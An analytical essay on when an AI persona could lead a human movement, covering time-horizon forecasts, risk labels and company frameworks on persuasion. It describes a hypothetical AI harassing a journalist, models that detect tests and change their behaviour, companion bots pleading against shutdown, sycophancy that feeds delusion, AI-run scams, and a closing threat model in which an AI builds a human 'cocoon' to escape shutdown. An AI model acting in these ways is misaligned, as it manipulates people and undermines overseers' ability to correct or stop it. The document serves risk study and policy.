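The estimates for long tasks are very uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had before November. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty interval for Mythos Preview alone means that a horizon of one working month could be anywhere from 6 to 17 months away.

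Some doublings may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. This is a good reason to distrust trends that include those years, but it doesn't explain the rapid progress since then, which took place in the harder range.

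The bigger problem is the kind of task METR used. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's original tasks differ from real work, all of which METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task automatically. None involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A rent campaign differs on every point. The landlords' association responds to what Wren does, tenants will attend only so many meetings, and Wren could lose the trust of a councillor whose vote it needs over one false claim in a leaflet.

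In its November update, METR tried to cover some of this gap with tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task involves leading anyone, but a leader needs to tell a promising plan from a useless one. These results suggest models can be poor at that even in AI research, which their developers care about a great deal.

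A 50% success rate is also too low for a long campaign. If Wren's six months consist of six stages and each has a 50% chance of success, all six succeed only 1.6% of the time. At 80% per stage, the figure is 26%. If Wren could retry each failed stage once, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing each stage would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of completing the campaign would rise to 18%. But a council that has just rejected a rent cap is unlikely to vote on it again a week later, and the second attempt will be harder if the first annoyed people.

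Training could raise these odds, but each campaign takes months and gives only one result. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer at once. Suppose one strategy wins 60% of campaigns and another wins 50%. A developer would need to run nearly 400 campaigns with each strategy to have a good chance of seeing which was better. Few cities would tolerate so many campaigns, and local politics would change before the results came in. The best data may come from records of past human campaigns, although these rarely show what would have happened if the organisers had done something else.

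### How far real work lags behind the benchmark

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own, which gives some idea of how AI performs on messier tasks. The first two rows of the table show OpenAI's figures. The other two come from a rough calculation that assumes the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task's length doubles.

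| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, the agents had a 50% chance of completing a bit over two hours of real research work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The length of real work they could complete at that success rate doubled about every five months, so their performance on real work was well behind the benchmark but improving at a similar rate.

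The length of task that agents finish 80% of the time hardly changed. This estimate is less certain because it lies far below the task lengths in the data, but it agrees with fuller analyses. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts this length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, agents are improving quickly at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly at finishing short tasks reliably.

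Running a movement involves some tasks that allow several attempts and others that must be done right the first time. Wren can write ten appeals and use the best one, but when it tells three hundred people a date, the date has to be right.

These figures may understate what agents can do, since researchers probably do easy things without counting them as tasks. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming, and there is no such figure for organising tenants.

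### Fast and slow forecasts

The general forecasts that people made in 2026 are decades apart, partly because they concern different events.

| Who | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, November | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement | 2027 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July | "Weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a text conversation in which it passes for human and an old video game | August 2028 |
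| Metaculus, July | A "general AI system", which must pass a two-hour version of the conversation test and also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April to May | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
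| Experts in the same survey | The same | 2050 |

None of these forecasts is about leading people. An AI could run a tenants' campaign without being better at tax law than nine in ten tax lawyers, so the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires much more than leading a movement does. The model car test is irrelevant to leading a movement. But a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI and still be unable to work out what to do when a council postpones a vote.

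Kokotajlo's forecast would matter most if it came true, because an AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion could presumably learn to organise people quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him making the forecast with regret, after METR's report on Anthropic. It adds that most people who worry about an AI takeover expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey before METR's report and Astra, so some of its respondents might now give earlier dates.

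The disagreement is largely about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to everything else. People who think it carries over almost completely can estimate from METR's chart when an AI could lead a movement, while those who think each occupation has its own unwritten knowledge and slow feedback will expect it to take decades. The Village's fundraising and the judgement tasks support the longer forecast for now, but the Village ran only two such campaigns, and the second used models from before Astra.

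### A conditional calendar

The calendar below shows when an AI could plan and organise a campaign at the stated success rate, under different assumptions about how hard campaigns are. The dates are based on the assumptions that progress continues at the stated rate without a long pause, that somebody gives the AI accounts, money and permission, and that the campaign takes either 167 or 2,000 hours of an organiser's work.

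| Assumption | Month of work | Year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns are as easy as METR's software tasks, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| The same, but the horizon doubles every 196 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |
| Campaigns are as hard as OpenAI's research tasks, and the 50% length doubles every 5 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| Campaigns are ten times as hard as that, so that 1 hour of campaigning counts as 10 hours of research | Late 2030 | Spring 2032 |
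| Campaigns are as hard as OpenAI's research tasks, but the AI must succeed 80% of the time | About 2041 | About 2047 |
| Practice on checkable tasks doesn't improve judgement about people | No date | No date |

The first two rows are probably too early, because a campaign is more like open-ended research than a coding task that a computer can mark. The third and fourth rows seem the most believable for a modest campaign with friendly volunteers, where failure wouldn't matter much. The fifth shows how much depends on reliability, but its dates are based on a three-minute change in a rough estimate. A new training method could also make those dates obsolete within a year.

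An AI would need favourable circumstances as much as human leaders do, so even a correct date in the table wouldn't be the date of the first large AI-led movement.

The assumption about permission could also be wrong in either direction. AI companies might forbid autonomous political campaigns and enforce the ban fairly well, but someone could ignore the ban by using an open model, which anyone can download and run. Open models usually trail the best ones by some months, so that person might have to wait a little longer than the table suggests.

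A human operator can already do the planning and leave only the conversations to an AI, so none of these dates applies to that case.

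## On what grounds are risks called near-term or medium-term?

Someone who calls an AI risk near-term may mean that it will arrive soon, that it needs only existing technology, that people understand it well, or that its damage would be limited. Risks from AI personas with followers are often near-term in some of these senses but not others. AI companies and governments mostly avoid such terms and sort risks by how severe the harm could be. They define severe harm differently, which helps explain why only some of their lists include persuasion.

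### Baum's three periods

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute defines the periods in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020). Near-term AI already exists, or developers are working on it and have a clear path to building and deploying it. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI falls between the two.

None of these definitions includes a date. Baum considered six ways to sort AI: by calendar, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impact and urgency. He chose feasibility for the near term and capability for the long term, because people who worry about each period tend to talk about it that way. He points out that this mixture has some odd results. AI installed in a B-52 bomber today would count as near-term even though it might still be running in the 2050s, since the US plans to fly the planes through that decade.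 Human-level AI would count as long-term even if it arrived within a few years.

By these definitions, Wren is near-term AI when it chats with tenants and remembers their leaking windows. It would probably be medium-term AI if it ran a six-month rent campaign by itself. Someone who expects METR's time-horizon trend to carry over to campaigning, however, might say the path is already clear and call it near-term. Baum admits that "clear" is vague.

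He also discusses a definition by the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, who sort AI by its role in society. In their medium term, people use AI on a larger scale and for more decisions but still largely control it. AI that directs itself belongs to the long term. An autonomous Wren would therefore be long-term AI, even if it were a mediocre organiser and could do nothing else well.

### Does the middle period interest both sides?

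An earlier paper, *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2018), divides AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to long-term AI. Baum suggested that the two groups stop arguing about which matters more and work on things that would help with both.

His medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is a period between the near term and the long term that matters to both presentists and futurists. Presentists lose interest as the AI in question becomes more speculative, while futurists gain interest as human-level AI gets closer. The hypothesis holds if there is a period when both groups are interested. If presentists lose interest before futurists gain it, there is a "dead zone" that neither group cares about.

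Baum thinks this depends largely on how much continuity there is between the periods. For example, when he wrote, autonomous weapons couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term ones might, so presentists who care about war have a reason to look ahead. Futurists might care about the same weapons because they could contribute to an arms race towards more advanced AI.

AI personas seem to fit the hypothesis fairly well. People who worry about lonely users depending on a companion would recognise the problem in a persona that recruits those users to a cause. People who worry about superintelligence might care whether an AI is leading a large bloc of voters when governments decide how to regulate it. But an AI-run tenants' movement could fall into the dead zone because it would seem too hypothetical to the first group and too harmless to the second.

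Baum worked out what each side should think from its values, without surveying either side. He found some support for the hypothesis in areas such as governance, where institutions can last for decades, and left other areas open. He expected that a long medium term would probably bring less continuity and a larger dead zone, so his hypothesis is more plausible if human-level AI is coming soon.

### Four questions behind one label

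Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the usual labels combine four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** are the effects on society immediate or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** should researchers consider harms of every size or concentrate on the largest?

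Each answer is a matter of degree. The first two are different meanings of "near-term", while the other two are more often people's reasons for working on a particular kind of problem.

A risk can combine these answers in ways that a single label doesn't show. Prunkl and Whittlestone are especially concerned that researchers will neglect the long-term effects of present-day AI, such as a lasting change in what people expect to keep private. If a city's tenants got used to asking Wren for advice instead of each other, their associations might decline over twenty years, even with today's AI.

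The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether working on the problem now was important and feasible. Similarly, knowing whether an AI-led movement is two or twenty years away doesn't settle how much harm it would do or whether we can ignore it.

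Two people could give the same four answers about a persona and still have different priorities. One might think we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for AI that doesn't exist yet. Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable* and argue that debates over whether human-level AI would transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technological change works. That may be true of predictions about whole societies, but it seems less true of whether an AI can run a rent campaign, because a few well-documented successes would change many people's minds.

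### Can today's AI contribute to a catastrophe?

Using Baum's definitions, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that near-term AI could contribute to extreme outcomes, although the labels can suggest that such outcomes belong only to the long term. They adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to it. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity directly but could push countries to build or use worse weapons.

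Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think current AI could be a risk factor in two main ways, neither of which requires human-level AI. Current AI can shift power between states, companies and citizens, for example through surveillance or a race between countries to build better AI. It can also damage the information people rely on.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war in the next thirty years, and one such war in twenty would lead to an existential catastrophe. The risk from such a war is then 0.5%. If AI made governments distrust each other enough to raise the chance of war to 11%, the risk would rise to 0.55%. Even this increase of 0.05 percentage points would amount to about four million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

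I made those numbers up. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe ways current AI could raise existential risk but don't estimate by how much. Almost anything that makes politics worse could count as a risk factor, so the term is useful mainly when somebody can estimate the size of the effect, and nobody can yet do that for AI personas. But the argument does show that a harm isn't minor just because existing technology can cause it.

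### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

People may not need to settle any of this before they agree on policy. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

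They also argue from history that divided experts have less influence. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which seems to have helped public debate. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have missed a similar chance.

Two of the proposed areas of agreement are close to the subject of AI personas. They are policy against AI-made disinformation and policy to protect people from "perception control", in which somebody unaccountable shapes what they see and believe. One side worries about manipulation today, while the other worries that a future generation could use such tools to make its own values permanent.

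For example, a tenants' advocate and someone who fears an AI takeover could both support a law requiring operators to keep logs of who chose a persona's messages. The advocate wants to know whom to sue, and the other supporter whether anyone was in charge. Stix and Maas warn that agreements like this can break down when the technology changes. The law depends on having an operator to fine. If someone set Wren running on an open model and disappeared, the advocate might lose interest in the law just when the other supporter most wanted to extend it. An agreement can also be too vague to matter. If the two agreed only that "personas should be responsible," an operator wouldn't know which logs to keep.

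### How official schemes classify persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework for dangerous capabilities, along with cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: the risk could plausibly lead to harm, OpenAI can measure it, the harm would be severe, the harm would be impossible with older tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

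OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It planned to handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

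The definition of severe harm was probably a bigger obstacle than measurement, since researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. The definition counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election isn't severe unless it leads to one of these. Influence that builds over many months also doesn't count as immediate, though it could be hard to undo.

The change drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, and that AI's persuasive abilities in politics remained contested. OpenAI still counts persuasion when it is a step towards some other severe harm. Under the framework, the company will study "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, including by tricking people if necessary.

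In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach. In the new framework, OpenAI sets risk levels for the other three risks but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for something like Wren, because a test before release can't show how many people will follow a persona or what its operator will ask of them.

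OpenAI is still changing its rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't seem to have published a new version yet. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, one of its five core values is now human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI said its current models don't fully follow the new version.

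In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google said the addition built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that the company has since tightened the security it requires for three types of capability, which appear to be CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Google has also added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to give earlier warning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses its newest model against both the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons.

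Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most capable models. This includes attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The EU's AI Act counts effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole as systemic risks, so a stolen election can qualify even if no one dies.

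The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks by cause. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, and discusses AI companions under risks to human autonomy. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) mentions both manipulation and AI psychosis among the report's risks. One of the six highlights in the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), is about deepfakes, but none is about persuasion.

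| Scheme | Where persuasion stands | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Removed in April 2025 | Deaths, injuries and economic damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | One of four systemic risks, without levels | Legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Has a critical capability level | Severe harm on a large scale |
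| EU code of practice | One of four systemic risks | Effects on rights and society, as well as safety |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Mainly under malicious use | Cause of the harm |

None of these schemes sorts persuasion by date, so OpenAI's decision to remove it doesn't imply that the company expects persuasive AI to arrive later than AI that helps with cyberattacks.

### One harassment campaign, several labels

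Suppose a local journalist reports that Wren has given tenants bad legal advice, and Wren urges its forty thousand subscribers to make her regret it. If 1% of them write to her, she gets 400 hostile messages. The next table compares a version in which a human operator orders the attack with one in which Wren decides by itself to silence the journalist and pursues the plan for months.

| Basis | The operator orders it | Wren plans it alone |
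|---|---|---|
| Date | Possible today | Perhaps between 2027 and the early 2030s, or much later |
| Capability | Existing chatbots are enough | Needs planning and judgement about people that no AI has shown |
| Certainty | Online harassment is well understood, but nobody has measured how many followers would obey a persona | Speculative |
| Severity | Serious for her, but far below the companies' thresholds | Much the same, unless Wren does it to many people |

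The first version is near-term by both date and capability, and the second is probably medium-term by both. They are about equally severe, so "medium-term" doesn't mean the second would be worse.

In a third version, no human orders the harassment and Wren doesn't plan it. The operator has told Wren to keep subscribers active. One of them complains about the article, and Wren replies that he should let the journalist know how he feels. It says something similar to everyone else who brings her up. No human chose those messages, but an ordinary chatbot could write each of them. Harassment by an autonomous persona is therefore medium-term only if it depends on a long plan.

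The severity also depends on the target. If Wren's followers drove a councillor to resign before the vote on the rent cap, the EU code's wording about high-stakes decision-makers might apply. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Harassment isn't on that list, but threatening to publish the journalist's private messages unless she withdrew the article might count as extortion. If other reporters stopped writing about AI personas as a result, the effect could last for years. The impact would then be long-term, although today's technology could cause it.

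Besides the companies' thresholds, many countries already have laws against harassment, and a prosecutor doesn't need to know whether the harm was near-term to enforce them.

### What happens when forecasts shorten?

When the labels are based on the calendar, a medium-term risk can become near-term as time passes, even if the risk itself hasn't changed. Baum notes that his periods are relative to 2019 and 2020, when he was writing. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave five to ten years as an example of the medium term, which from 2020 meant 2025 to 2030. By the calendar, much of what they called medium-term is now near-term or has already happened.

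Forecasts can also change. Suppose people in 2020 expected some ability to arrive in 2045, and by 2026 they expect it in 2032. The ability was 25 years away and is now six years away. Of that 19-year difference, six years come from the passage of time and 13 from the new forecast. An official who handles "long-term" risks might pass the problem to a colleague who handles "medium-term" ones, although nobody has learned anything about how harmful the ability would be.

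A boundary like Etzioni's can quickly become outdated. In 2016, he treated the next 25 years as the foreseeable horizon, which meant it ended in 2041. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a median of 2050 for AI that outdoes nearly all professionals, nine years past that horizon. But 25 years from 2026 is 2051, so their forecast now falls just inside.

Capability labels are more stable. If a harm requires an AI that can run a campaign for months, that stays true whether such an AI arrives in 2027 or 2047. But people can be wrong about which capability a harm requires, as the third version of the harassment story shows.

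### Should plans depend on triggers or dates?

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

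In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The advantage of triggers is that stronger safeguards were required whether or not anyone had forecast the date correctly.

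But these triggers depend on tests, which can be unreliable. According to the International AI Safety Report's press release, some models can detect when people are testing them and change their behaviour. A short test with strangers would also miss any trust Wren had built up over a year. In these company frameworks, the developer usually judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

The choice of measure also matters. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported in December that OpenAI wanted leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent to an AI's IQ, but wanted to combine it with other tests. Perplexity would probably be a poor way to decide when safeguards against persuasion are needed, because it tends to improve with scale, while persuasiveness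 in the British experiments depended more on post-training.

Triggers can also come too late for preparation that takes years. For that, planners need a date:

latest start = earliest plausible arrival − time needed to prepare

Suppose a law on autonomous political personas takes three years to pass and enforce. If an AI could run a modest campaign by mid-2029, work on the law should have begun in mid-2026. If the most optimistic reading of METR's trend is right and the date is April 2027, work should have begun in April 2024. If such an AI won't exist until 2041, legislators can wait until 2038 to start.

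Which date to plan for depends on the drawbacks of acting too early. Requiring operators to keep logs is a small burden and would already help with human-run personas, so it makes sense to start now. A ban on autonomous campaigning could block useful tools for years before the danger was real, so it would be better to draft it early, based on forecasts, and bring it into force only when an AI passed a stated test.

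Regulators could also require independent checks based on the size of a persona's following, for example once 100,000 people a month read its messages. They would need no forecast or persuasion test, and the rule would apply whether a human or an AI was in charge. However, an operator could avoid the checks by splitting the audience among twenty personas with 5,000 readers each. The rule would therefore have to combine the audiences of all personas under common control, and that control could be hard to prove.

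## Which harms belong to which period?

In this section, a near-term harm is one that present systems can cause, and a medium-term harm is one that needs further abilities, regardless of when they arrive. Today's chatbots can already leave people dependent or deluded, talk to people on behalf of human fraudsters and campaigners, and let a company steer users who revere its product. The medium-term harms would need abilities that AI hasn't clearly shown. An AI might organise followers by itself, an ideology might keep its members through constant contact with AI, or a movement might make an AI politically hard to switch off.

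### What present systems can do

A chatbot's ordinary agreeableness can lead to dependence and delusion without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* (2025) describes a loop in which the system goes along with a user's belief, the user trusts the system more, and the belief becomes firmer. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that her landlord is listening through the smoke alarm. The chatbot calls the worry understandable and explains how somebody could hide a microphone there. The tenant returns the next night with more evidence and stops raising the subject with her sister, who laughed at it. The paper calls the result "lasting epistemic lock-in", which may be too strong, since many of the people absorbed in spiralism in 2025 later recovered.

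A human operator can deliberately exploit the same kind of trust. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer courts someone over a long period and then steers them towards a fraudulent investment platform. These operations now depend on trafficked or coerced workers, who each manage dozens of conversations at once. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in this role. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans. Doing a task in a study is very different from handing over your savings, but the experiment suggests that AI could take over the most labour-intensive part of the scam. A political operator could build trust in the same way and then ask for a vote.

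A product's owner can also steer its devoted users. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that whoever controls people's AI "friends" could use them to deliver personalised disinformation. If a property company bought Wren, it could add one line to Wren's hidden instructions. Wren would still remember the leaking window and ask after the sister, but it would advise tenants to accept the landlord's first offer.

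A company could steer its chatbot's users without any new AI ability, though there is no confirmed case of one doing so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a related case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Users could leave if they discovered the steering, but the most devoted ones would probably be the slowest to believe it.

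### Does persuasion have to come first?

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argued that persuasive AI would be a separate danger, rather than part of a larger one, only if it arrived well before AI capable of long-horizon planning. A misaligned AI that could plan for months across many fields might also hack, bribe or set up companies, so persuasion would be just one of its methods. People worried about such an AI should concentrate on its goals, because making it less persuasive would still leave it with its other methods.

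Barnes thought a gap of several years was plausible because developers get far more feedback on short conversations than on long plans. The gap also has to be long enough for people to adopt the technology, which she expected to take several years. If assistants met her standard in late 2025 and an AI can run a modest campaign by April 2027, the earliest date in the calendar above, the gap is about a year and a half. If no AI can do that until mid-2029, the gap is more than three and a half years. Barnes's own planning threshold is stricter and would make the gap longer. A year and a half is long enough for scams and emotional dependence, but too short for a child to grow up with an AI tutor.

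The gap between persuasive AI and AI that can plan may be too short for persuasion to reshape a society. Barnes allowed for this, and the rapid growth in time horizons since she wrote makes it more likely. But the gap could last for decades if agents remain poor at judging people and plans. Even if it is short, some people could lose money to a persona before it ends.

Barnes guessed that the risk from persuasion, apart from alignment failure, was about a tenth as large as the risk from alignment failure. She also thought that about a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society. If the risk of such a failure were, for illustration, 20%, the separate risk from persuasion would be about 2%, and the risk of a failure in which mass persuasion played a large part would be about 5%. Both risks are relevant to deciding whether to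 work on persuasion.

She later thought her essay had focused too much on which ability would arrive first. The bigger danger might be a society that solves alignment only in a narrow sense, where AIs do what their users ask but people still aren't "philosophically competent" enough to stop persuasion from distorting how they work out what they value. For example, if every parent asked an AI tutor to raise their child in the family's beliefs, and the tutors did it well, the children might never seriously consider another view.

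In that case the length of the gap hardly matters, because the harm would continue after planning AI arrived. A reader of the essay pointed out that philosophy is an especially hard case, because developers can ask people whether an argument persuaded them as easily as in any other subject, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a philosophical argument is correct.

### Ideologies that keep their members

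Barnes's account of ideological lock-in starts from competition between belief systems. Religions and political movements that encourage their members to spread the faith tend to grow, but their growth is limited because children drift away and converts misunderstand the doctrine or lose interest. An AI companion or tutor that talked to members every day could reduce these losses.

A small change in retention can decide whether a movement grows or shrinks. For example, every 100 members of a movement might raise 100 children and win 20 converts in each generation.

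| Upbringing | Children who stay | Converts | Members after one generation | Members after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 20 | 70 | 34 |
| With daily AI contact | 90 | 20 | 110 | 133 |

The AI in this example keeps existing members from leaving but doesn't increase the number of converts. Keeping members may be much easier than changing minds, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

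Fear could then make people cut themselves off from other groups. Parents who thought a rival group's AI might win over their children would have a reason to allow only their own group's AI. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about a quarter of people in Britain and about 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing political party. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts a similar retreat into enclaves, where people dismiss any outside information as a possible sophisticated lie.

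None of this requires a leader. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay based on a talk, claims that cultural evolution running on AI is an existential risk. One of its examples of culture's effects is the large crosses on Alpine summits, which human biology does little to explain. Ideas can get people to carry heavy things up mountains even if nobody planned how those ideas would spread, and ideas that AI systems pass on might also change what people do without anyone planning it.

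There are good reasons to doubt that lock-in would be so complete. People leave religions because they move to a city, fall in love with an outsider or get bored, and a tutor can't prevent all of that. A doubting teenager could also ask an ordinary chatbot at any hour for the best arguments against the family's beliefs. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, AI tutors are not much better at conveying an ideology than state schools are, because training an AI to instill opinions that last for years requires years of data. Nobody has measured whether an AI companion makes people more likely to stay in a movement.

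### Who would object to switching it off?

In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for ten years ahead, companies use companion bots to fight regulation. Users feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down" and oppose the law that threatens it.

Daniel Kokotajlo tried a version of this on GPT-3 after reading the essay. In five conversations, he asked it about an imaginary bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. By his count, its answers supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and were confused once. He concluded that if users rewarded such pleas, chatbots might begin pleading for themselves without any company asking them to. Five conversations with an old model can't show how likely that is, but companion apps have since produced similar pleas when users tried to leave.

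The nearest real case is the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which succeeded in 2025 and failed in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported almost 6,000 signatures on one petition in 2025, and Gizmochina (2026) reported more than 22,000 on another in 2026. The #keep4o movement was also better organised by then, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a formal campaign by "a global coalition of AI users and developers". The campaign may have failed the second time because so few ChatGPT users still chose the model.

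People also protested for reasons other than attachment. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 X accounts over nine days. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, and 13% were about losing a tool that people relied on for work. Lai concluded that people protested collectively mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice about the change. The sample is too small and specific to represent everyone who missed the model, but the findings suggest that companies could avoid some of these protests by making changes gradually.

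An AI could also become hard to switch off even if it had no devotees. A hospital that couldn't schedule operations without its AI, for example, would be a more persuasive opponent of a shutdown than thousands of grieving users. Barnett argues that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, the most visible downsides of restraining it will grow. He rates this dependence, together with public support for AI, as difficult to reverse. He rates companies' political influence as reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

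Barnett suggests that governments could let people keep using existing AI systems while restricting the training of more advanced ones. This would remove much of the reason to protest, but it wouldn't help if the popular AI was itself the dangerous one.

### The Memetic Cocoon

A forum post from late 2025, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, describes how an AI might build such a movement on purpose. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is the human support that would protect the AI. The author calls the argument very uncertain and doesn't claim this scenario is the most likely way for an AI to take over.

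It assumes an AI with a detailed understanding of history and psychology whose values don't fully match ours. The AI can plan for the long term and has permission to talk to a great many people. But it can't safely seize power stations, weapons or other physical infrastructure, because it runs in a few large data centres and people would shut it down if they caught it trying. It also assumes that some technical obstacle stops AI from quickly becoming more capable, so this situation lasts.

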